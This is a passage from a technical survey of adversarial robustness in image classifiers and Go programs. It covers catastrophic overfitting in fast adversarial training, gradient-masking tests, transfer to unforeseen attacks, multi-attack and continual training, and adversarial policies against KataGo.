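| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Change left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random change | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random change | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random change | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy gives no warning, since the two failed models do about as well on clean images as the others.

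Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse batch by batch in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM. Within 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The training attack no longer produced harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

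A random start makes the collapse rarer but does not prevent it. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows a run with random starts that collapsed at epoch 91. Li and colleagues ran the method with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. Wong and colleagues' method therefore worked partly because they used a short schedule. Multi-step training can also collapse, though less often, according to *SORA* (2026).

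### Proposed causes

Wong and colleagues blamed the collapse on a lack of variety in the training attack. If FGSM starts from the unaltered image, it changes each value by exactly +ε or −ε, or leaves it alone when its gradient is zero. A network can become robust to changes of those sizes and remain vulnerable to sizes in between. When the team attacked a collapsed model with PGD, the successful changes did tend to be between zero and ε in size.

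Li and colleagues found that variety was not essential. They measured robust accuracy every ten batches and saw that even successful runs collapsed, but recovered within a few batches. They then removed the random start and ran PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped sharply. The model stayed robust through several collapses. On their account, a random start helps because it sometimes finds a harmful direction again after the gradient has stopped pointing to one.

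Several groups have looked for what changes around the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few "abnormal" examples appear beforehand, and that the attack lowers their loss instead of raising it. Gui and colleagues saw something similar during the collapse, when the attack made the model correctly classify most of the training images it had been getting wrong. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern.

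Pan asked why training does not repair the damage. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the loss is so flat along that line, training barely pushes the weights back. This explains well why a collapse can last, but less well why it begins. Many of these accounts may describe the same event at different levels, and no experiment has yet isolated one cause.

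### Detecting and preventing the collapse

The simplest safeguard is to run PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy drops suddenly. Wong and colleagues used five PGD steps, which take about 1,400F for a batch of 128 images, or roughly half a percent of a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10. This check raised the final robust accuracy of the model trained from unaltered images from 0.00% to 38.86%, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended early.

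Testing with too weak an attack will miss the collapse. Pan found that robust accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the model. Three such steps change a pixel value by at most 6/255, which is less than the budget of 8/255.

Other remedies change the training itself. N-FGSM draws the random start from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. GradAlign penalises the network when its gradients at neighbouring points differ in direction, which keeps a single step informative but requires extra backward passes. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, and LIET removes label information during training.

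In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared these and other methods on CIFAR-10, using the same network (ResNet-18), 100 epochs of training and no extra data for each. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
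| "Free" | 75.20% | 48.83% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 52.87% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao keep the weights that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, which selects a checkpoint from before any collapse. They conclude that single-step methods can match or beat PGD training. However, PGD does slightly better than the best single-step methods on CIFAR-10 when it uses weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average and adds almost no computation. The best single-step methods come within half a point of that result in well under half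 the training time, and N-FGSM comes within three points in 32 minutes.

Faster adversarial training methods that succeed on CIFAR-10 can work less well on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT had 14.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.90% for PGD with weight averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than the PGD training it is meant to replace. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that penalising abnormal examples eliminates the collapse, but in the results Pan compiled, a version of that method averaged only 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. LIET did better than either, reaching 19.88% on Tiny-ImageNet in 40% of the time that PGD with weight averaging took to reach 19.77%.

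Recent variants of adversarial training need less compute and are less prone to collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* adapts the norm of the training attack to how concentrated the gradients are, using 1.02 times the compute of FGSM training. Its 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack also depends on a noisy start and a consistency term. Pan's method keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to that average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack and took about half the time of PGD training.

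The reset has to come quickly. On one seed, using a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

As of 2026, developers can usually avoid catastrophic overfitting in small networks on small images, and a PGD check during training catches most of the remaining cases. Much of the recent evidence comes from one group, since Pan also led the work on LIET and the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't allow extra data, so it doesn't show whether single-step training would be enough for the long runs on synthetic images that produced the record models.

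### Robust overfitting

Full PGD training has a slower failure, called robust overfitting, in which the model gradually loses robust accuracy on new images after the developer lowers the learning rate. Rice and colleagues studied it in 2020. According to Li and colleagues, the main finding of that study was that almost none of the recent refinements to PGD training did better than an ordinary learning-rate schedule with early stopping.

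Catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness even on the training images, so testing one training batch is enough to detect it. Robust overfitting shows only on held-out images, and strengthening the training attack does not fix it, because that attack is already working properly.

Robust overfitting and the sudden collapse may still have overlapping causes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that the network loses features shared by several classes in both cases, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in the sudden collapse.

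### Gradient masking and how to test for it

A collapsed model is an example of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. Gradient masking can occur without any loss of clean accuracy. For example, if the last layer multiplies all its scores by a large number, the most probable class stays the same. But the model becomes so confident that the cross-entropy loss is almost flat, and an attack that follows its gradient fails to find adversarial examples.

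High accuracy under attack could mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The following tests, all for the stated norm, help distinguish the two.

1. Run PGD with 10, 20, 50 and then more steps. Accuracy should fall and level off. If a single-step attack does more damage than PGD, suspect masking.
2. Repeat the attack from several random starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. In the single-step ImageNet models of Wong and colleagues, going from one start to ten lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points, a good sign.
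3. Raise ε well beyond the budget. At 128/255 the attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. If measured accuracy stays higher, the attack is failing.
4. Run all of AutoAttack at the stated budget, on the final weights.
5. Compare its gradient-free part, Square Attack, with the gradient-based parts. If Square Attack defeats images that the others could not, the gradients are misleading. In Pan's models, it found nothing that the two PGD-based attacks had missed.
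6. Design an adaptive attack. An adversarially trained network has no extra machinery to get around, so this mostly means trying other losses, targets and starting points. If the developer has added anything else, such as a filter on the input, the attack has to account for it.

Passing the first test alone is not enough. One method in Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE, averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs. If one bad run explains the spread under both attacks, the model from that run scored about 37% under PGD and about 3% under AutoAttack. The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. In the table above, LIET is more accurate than PGD training with weight averaging under 50-step PGD, but less accurate under AutoAttack.

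Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested how much AutoAttack misses. They built a larger pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, and measured how much accuracy each attack removes across a range of perturbation budgets. On 13 models under the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was 98.3% to 99.7% as effective as the whole pool. A selection from the pool, limited to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the models. The selection used almost three quarters of those passes for random restarts. AutoAttack therefore remains a good test for this norm, though an attack outside the pool could do better than AutoAttack and the pool.

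For very small networks, robustness can be computed exactly. Wong and colleagues trained two such networks on handwritten digits, one with FGSM and random starts and the other with 40-step PGD, and used a mathematical solver to check every permitted change at ε = 0.1. The solver verified 96.8% of images for the FGSM model and 96.7% for the PGD model. Their accuracy under PGD attack was 97.53% and 97.66%, so the attacks overestimated robustness by less than one percentage point. At ε = 0.3 the solver was too slow to finish.

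## Adversarially trained models under attacks they were not trained on

A model can pass all the tests in the previous section, which cover only perturbations in the set S, and still fail under a different kind of attack. The loss that adversarial training minimises does not include changes outside S, so training does not select for weights that withstand them. Two networks can have the same loss on every attacked training image and still behave very differently when the images are rotated.

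Robustness outside S therefore has to come from something other than the training objective. Some of it comes from overlap between S and the perturbations the new attack allows. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by about 2.3 levels, well within an ℓ∞ budget of eight levels. An attacker who puts the same ℓ2 budget into one value changes it by 127 levels, which training within that ℓ∞ budget does not cover. Beyond the overlap, transfer depends on which patterns the network relies on, and attacking the network is the only way to measure it.

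### How much robustness carries over

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, then tested it against twelve kinds of attack. The table gives eight of them.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 85.53% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 (used in training) | every value, by up to eight levels | 50.98% |
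| ℓ2, 0.5 | values, within a total budget | 59.36% |
| ReColor | the colour of each pixel | 56.27% |
| JPEG | the image's compressed encoding | 54.02% |
| Gabor | adds a patterned noise | 68.94% |
| Snow | adds snowflakes | 36.79% |
| Elastic | warps the image smoothly | 51.00% |
| StAdv | shifts pixels by small distances | 6.34% |
| Worst of all twelve for each image | any one of the above or four others | 1.31% |

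The other four attacks, called Pixel, Kaleidoscope, Wood and Glitch, left accuracies of 20.57%, 39.44%, 64.24% and 75.94%. Averaged over all twelve attacks, accuracy was 48.66%, only about two points below the figure for the attack used in training. But when an attacker can choose the attack that works on each image, the model classifies only about one image in 76 correctly, so the small drop in the average does not mean that robustness transfers almost fully.

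StAdv does so much damage because it moves pixels instead of changing their values directly. Shifting a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the values there by far more than eight levels. Rotating or translating the whole picture has the same effect.

These accuracies depend heavily on the chosen budgets, so the ℓ∞-trained network's higher accuracy under ℓ2 does not mean that it resists ℓ2 attacks better than ℓ∞ attacks. A network that the same team trained against ℓ2 attacks reached 70.02% accuracy under ℓ2, about eleven points more than the ℓ∞-trained network, but only 29.38% under ℓ∞ and 0.79% under StAdv.

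Comparisons across datasets can mislead for the same reason. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues report that a WRN-50-2 with ℓ∞ training on ImageNet kept 62.30% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, six points below its clean accuracy. The ℓ2 budget was 64/255, which changes each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by about a sixth of an intensity level if spread evenly. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, a ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ training fell from 84.32% clean accuracy to 56.99% under attack.

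An attacker who keeps the norm used in training but raises ε is also using perturbations the model was not trained on. Accuracy can only fall as ε grows, but it falls at different rates in different models, so their ranking can change. Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from RobustBench's standard value changed the rank of nearly every defence. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The most robust model at 8/255 may therefore be a poor choice for someone who expects larger perturbations.

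The same problem affects detectors, which try to recognise attacked inputs instead of classifying them correctly. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network on ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 to check a classifier's answers. On CIFAR-10, 57% of successful ℓ∞ attacks on the classifier also got past the detector, compared with 96% of ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 3.0. On STL-10, another image collection, the order was reversed, with 51% for ℓ∞ and 38% for ℓ2.

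Image size may explain the reversal. A CIFAR-10 change within the ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 can make much larger changes than any used in training. STL-10 images normally measure 96 by 96 pixels, so the same ℓ∞ budget allows an ℓ2 size of up to 5.2.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built the ImageNet-UA benchmark from six attacks that developers agree not to train on: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Snow, Gabor and Fog. Snow and Fog optimise the snowflakes or fog to cause errors, which causes far more errors than random weather does. Eight of the twelve attacks above come from a later version of this benchmark.

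Six attacks with six different kinds of budget are hard to compare, so Kang and colleagues measured each against a specialist. For every attack they trained networks on that attack alone and recorded the best accuracy anyone could get that way. They then chose six attack sizes, ranging from barely harmful to severe, so that the specialists' accuracies would be similar for every attack. A model's score against attack A is

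$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy at size ε_k and ATA is the specialist's. A score of 50 means that, over the six sizes together, the model is right half as often as a model trained for that attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six unforeseen attacks.

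They calculated it for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Budgets in the table are in levels from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
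| ℓ∞, ε = 16 and ℓ2, ε = 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training transfers to attacks the models were not trained on, since even the worst of these robust models scores more than twice as high as the standard one. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget past about eight levels makes the model more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and less robust to the others. A developer who tests only with ℓ∞ attacks would see an increase from 8 to 16 as an improvement.

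Training against ℓ2 attacks transferred better, including to Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like ℓ2 noise, but it did not help against Fog. An mUAR of about 50 is still well below the scores above 80 that models reach against the specific attack they were trained on.

Training without attacks can also improve robustness to unseen attacks. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score only from 13.4 to 19.0. These gains are much smaller than those from adversarial training, but the models lose no clean accuracy.

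*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark with more attacks, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like the earlier benchmark, it divides a model's accuracy by a specialist's, here a ResNet-18 trained on the exact attack and strength. It reports the average of these ratios over all 180 attacks and also the lowest, which is a harsher score.

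The highest average score was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. If a specialist classified 60% of images correctly under the most damaging attack, a ratio of 3.30 would mean about 2% for the defended model, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Taking the minimum over 180 attacks is a severe test, because a single unusually strong setting could make a model fail. However, the ratio already accounts for the difficulty of each attack, since the specialist was tested on it too.

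Elastic attacks, which warp the image, and StAdv, which shifts its pixels, were the hardest for models that had not trained on them. The best average ratio was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv.

Several methods that improve robustness within the trained perturbation set helped less against attacks outside it. Larger networks generally did worse than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, both on average and in the worst case, which Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the trained attack. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio but hardly changed the worst case. Training for more epochs raised the average and lowered the worst case, mainly because of the elastic attacks. The network sizes and data volumes that produce record robust accuracy under ℓ∞ may therefore do little against an attacker who can choose a different attack.

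### New opponents in Go

Robustness looks easier to achieve in the game of Go, because programs already play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well against attackers does not inherently require playing worse against everyone else. Go also lets researchers test adversarial training over several rounds, in which attackers can adapt to each defence.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its operator sets how much it searches per move, measured in visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a "cyclic" attack, in which the attacker gets the program to form a ring of connected stones. The program misjudges the danger to the ring, and the attacker captures it. The trained attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. One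 of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions from this attack as the starting point for 0.08% of the program's training games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the defended program never lost to the original attacker. After they trained that attacker further against the defended program, it won 92% of games. The further training used 8% as much compute as the defence had, and a slight variant of the attacker's old strategy was enough.

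More search and more training positions did not remove the weakness. After the developer added positions from the newer attacks, another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The team also found an unrelated weakness. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The attacker using this method won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search.

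Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the new version. With a modest amount of search, the program learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. It still lost to new attackers:

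- The attacker from the final round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Its training had taken 26% of the program's total compute.
- An attacker that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% of the program's compute. It became less effective when the program searched more.

Both used cyclic attacks, with rings of different shapes and sizes. The program apparently learned each shape separately, whereas a person who has learned to handle one can handle the others about as easily. Replacing its convolutional network with a vision transformer did not help either, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, where the only opponent chooses moves in the same way as the program.

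All of these attackers stayed within the threat model. They made legal moves and could query the network but not see its weights. The defence failed because training had covered only the strategies that earlier attackers had found. PGD searches an ℓ∞ perturbation set fairly thoroughly, but no comparable search exists for strategies in Go. Adversarial training therefore needs both a complete list of what the attacker may do and a good way to search those options. This is a problem wherever attackers have many distinct strategies, including in attacks on text.

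### Training on several attacks at once

A developer who can name the likely attacks can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to do this. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the results. The max strategy matches an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image, so it is the natural choice for security.

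Running three ten-step attacks takes 60F per image, compared with 20F for one attack. The max strategy then needs about three more forward passes to compare the finished images. The avg strategy updates the weights using three images instead of one.

Two methods take less compute. The first picks one of the three attacks at random for each batch. This takes no more compute than ordinary adversarial training, but the model trains against each attack on only about a third of the batches. The second is multi steepest descent, which Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020. At every step, it computes one gradient, tries a step in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. With three norms, a step takes about 5F, with 2F for the gradient and 3F for trying the candidates.

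| Training with three attack types, ten steps | Attack | Comparison and update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack only | 20F | 3F | 23F |
| One attack at random per batch | 20F | 3F | 23F |
| Multi steepest descent | 50F | 3F | 53F |
| Max | 60F | 6F | 66F |
| Avg | 60F | 9F | 69F |

These totals assume that every attack step takes 2F. An attack that renders snow or warps an image takes longer, and Kang and colleagues needed 30 steps instead of ten for the Elastic attack.

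Training on several attacks takes more compute, but the benefit varies. Tramèr and Boneh found that a model trained this way usually makes errors on 5 to 10% more images under each attack than a model trained on that attack alone. Kang and colleagues found that training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the compute of training on ℓ2 alone and raised the mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1 gave worse results than ℓ1 alone.

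Robustness also depends on how training combines the attacks. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues compared several methods on ResNet-18, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2. Relative to training on ℓ∞ alone, averaging the two losses raised accuracy under ℓ2 from 56.99% to 61.34% but lowered it under ℓ∞ from 44.37% to 39.48%. Multi steepest descent raised both slightly, to 58.97% under ℓ2 and 46.08% under ℓ∞, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. On the larger WRN-32-10, it raised accuracy under ℓ2 from 53.97% to 67.12% without lowering it under ℓ∞.

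Wang and colleagues' method trains one copy of the network per norm and periodically averages the weights. On ResNet-18 it reached 65.09% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 46.24% under ℓ∞ attacks. It takes about 46F per image for two norms, by the count used here. Some of the gain may come from weight averaging, which by itself added about six points under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark. The "union" accuracy that Wang and colleagues report is the mean of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, so it overstates robustness to an attacker who can choose between the two norms.

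Training on several attacks can also produce gradient masking. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. It seemed to resist all three until they tried attacks that use no gradients, which cut its accuracy to 52%. Separate networks were already highly robust to each kind of attack on these digits.

An ensemble of two such networks, each robust to one kind of attack, may be robust to neither. Training on several attacks still requires the defender to specify every attack type and its budget before training starts.

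### Why robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals the correct label most of the time. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny.

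Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. No single weak feature is much use, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The two attackers have these budgets:

- The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. That is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which reverses the evidence from the sum. It is far too little to flip x₀ from 1 to −1.
- The ℓ1 attacker has a total budget of 2. That is exactly enough to flip x₀. Reversing the weak features would take a total of 600.

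A classifier that relies on x₀ resists the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the sum. Combining the two kinds of evidence cannot help, because inputs from class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs from class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both cases, x₀ is usually 1 and the weak features average −0.03. Any classifier that labels one of these inputs correctly must mislabel the other, so its error averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

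A second theorem covers ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and translations. The features form a grid, and the spatial attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak features. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N, so when N is large, robustness to one attack conflicts almost completely with robustness to the other.

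Both proofs assume that the data has one strong feature and many weak ones, and that the attack budgets are large enough to reverse each kind of evidence. With smaller budgets, the argument no longer rules out a classifier that resists both kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. The loss of 5 to 10 points that they measured on real images is far smaller than the total conflict in the theorems. The multi steepest descent results on WRN-32-10 suggest that a good training method can sometimes avoid most of this loss.

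Even a model that resists every attack on a list may fail when someone combines them. Tramèr and Boneh consider an attacker who splits the perturbation budget between two kinds of change. If the classifier is close to linear around each image, combining ℓ∞ noise with a rotation is more effective than using either alone, whereas combining two kinds of ℓp noise is no more effective than using the better one. They observed the same difference in networks trained on real images.

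### Perceptual distance and regularisation

A developer can try to describe every change that people would hardly notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi did this in 2021 with LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network and matches human judgements of similarity better than ℓp norms do. In perceptual adversarial training, the attack may make any change within a fixed LPIPS distance. The developer doesn't have to list attacks such as rotations, colour shifts or noise, but does have to choose the distance measure and its limit. Calculating the distance adds computation to each attack step, unless the classifier's own activations can be used for it.

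Models trained this way took two of the top three places for worst-case robustness in *MultiRobustBench*, but with ratios of only 3.30 and 3.04. Their clean accuracies were 72.47% and 71.58%, compared with 91.79% for the model that ranked second on average robustness. The benchmark's nine attack types also include LPIPS attacks, so it partly tests these models on the kind of attack they were trained on. On this evidence, perceptual training protects against a broader set of changes, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy, and an attacker who picks the right attack still defeats it.

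The model with 3.30 also used variation regularisation, which Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proposed in 2022. The developer trains on one known attack as usual and adds a penalty for how far apart the model's outputs can get within the known perturbation set:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta_1,\,\delta_2\in\mathcal{S}} \big\|g(x+\delta_1) - g(x+\delta_2)\big\|_2\Big]$$

δ₁ and δ₂ are two permitted changes to the same image x, g gives the model's raw score for each class, and E is the average over the training images. The aim is to learn a function that changes slowly in general, so that it also changes slowly under attacks that nobody specified. Training still requires specifying at least one attack, because that attack defines S.

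Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested this penalty and three alternatives on the ℓ∞-trained network from the start of this section. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation penalises the distance from the clean image's output to the furthest attacked output. The other two penalise changes under random noise, which requires no attack.

| Penalty added to ℓ∞ training | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Worst of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
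| None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 1.31% |
| Variation | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 5.08% |
| Adversarial ℓ2 | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 5.52% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 6.28% |
| Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 8.36% |

All four helped against StAdv. The noise penalties helped most, but they reduced accuracy on clean images and under the attack used in training. Worst-case accuracy remained below the 10% expected from guessing in all four cases.

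The theory behind the penalty shows why its effect is limited. The difference in loss between two attacks is provably at most a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a sampling term. Each distance is how far one of the attacks can push the model's outputs, averaged over the images. The penalty reduces the distance for the known attack, but training reduces the distance for the unknown attack only if smoothness happens to carry over to that attack.

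### Updating a model as attacks appear

Developers can also accept that they will miss some attacks and update the model when a new one appears. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues call this continual robust training. They first trained a network for 100 epochs on ℓ2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks one at a time, fine-tuning for ten epochs after each.

Fine-tuning on only the newest attack made the network less robust to the earlier ones. Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.70% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks then lowered its accuracy under StAdv from 54.50% to 11.17%. After the last update, the network correctly classified only 2.49% of images when an attacker could choose among the four attacks.

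Replaying old attacks during fine-tuning prevents most of this. One method uses the max strategy over all known attacks. Another, from Croce and Hein, samples one attack per batch, with a higher probability for attacks that currently cause more errors. The table compares both methods with training from scratch on all four attacks. The hours for the continual methods include the initial training and all three updates.

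| Method | Clean | Average over four attacks | Worst of four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, max | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, avg | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, one at random | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Continual, max | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.75 |
| Continual, Croce and Hein's method with adversarial ℓ2 penalty | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

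The continual methods came close to the best worst-case accuracy in less than half the time. The saving is larger for a defender who already has a robust model, because each update with the penalty took only about three hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results. The times for training from scratch include only the hours up to the best epoch, so a full run would take longer.

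The penalty did not improve final worst-case accuracy over the continual max strategy, which took the same total time. It did improve clean accuracy and gave some protection before the updates. The penalty raised the accuracy of the initial network, trained only on ℓ2 attacks, from 1.24% to 31.27% against the worst of the four attacks, but increased its training time from 8.68 to 17.17 hours. The protection was much weaker in the tests against twelve attacks, where a smaller penalty raised the ℓ2-trained network's worst-case accuracy from 0.10% to 5.94%.

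Continual training requires the defender to specify an initial attack and add each later attack after someone discovers it. The model stays vulnerable to a new attack until the defender learns of it, writes a version that can run during training, and finishes the update. The Go experiments suggest that an attacker can then find another variant with a small fraction of the compute the defence used.

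### How a defender would notice

Neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under the trained attack reveals these failures. The ℓ∞-trained network above had 85.53% clean accuracy and 50.98% under the trained attack, both normal for its type, but it misclassified almost every image under StAdv. AutoAttack at the stated budget would not reveal the failures either, because all four of its attacks stay inside the perturbation set.

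The defender has to attack the model with changes that played no part in training. The experiments above suggest how to design such a test:

1. Hold back several kinds of attack and never train on them. They should include at least one that moves pixels, such as StAdv or an elastic warp, since these did the most damage. Once a held-back attack enters training, the defender needs a new one.
2. Run each attack at a range of sizes. Kang and colleagues show a model trained on ℓ2 that appears to resist Elastic at small sizes and collapses at larger ones.
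3. Plot accuracy against ε for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, as Scionis and colleagues recommend. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change produce the whole curve in one run. A steep drop just beyond the training budget means that the model depends heavily on the attacker respecting it.
4. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, and report that figure beside the average.
5. Where no standard search covers the attacker's options, as in Go, train a new attacker against the finished system. Testing against the attackers used in training will give far too favourable a result.

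Such tests take a lot of computation but are feasible. Kang and colleagues used 200 attack steps at each of six sizes, which takes 2,400F per image for one kind of attack and 14,400F for all six kinds, ignoring the work of drawing the snow or fog. The total for all six is less than twice the 8,800F minimum for AutoAttack on an image that withstands it. Training a new attacker takes more computation. The one that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version of KataGo was already winning over 60% at 256 visits after 500 days of computing on one V100 graphics card.

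## Building a smoothed classifier and certifying its predictions

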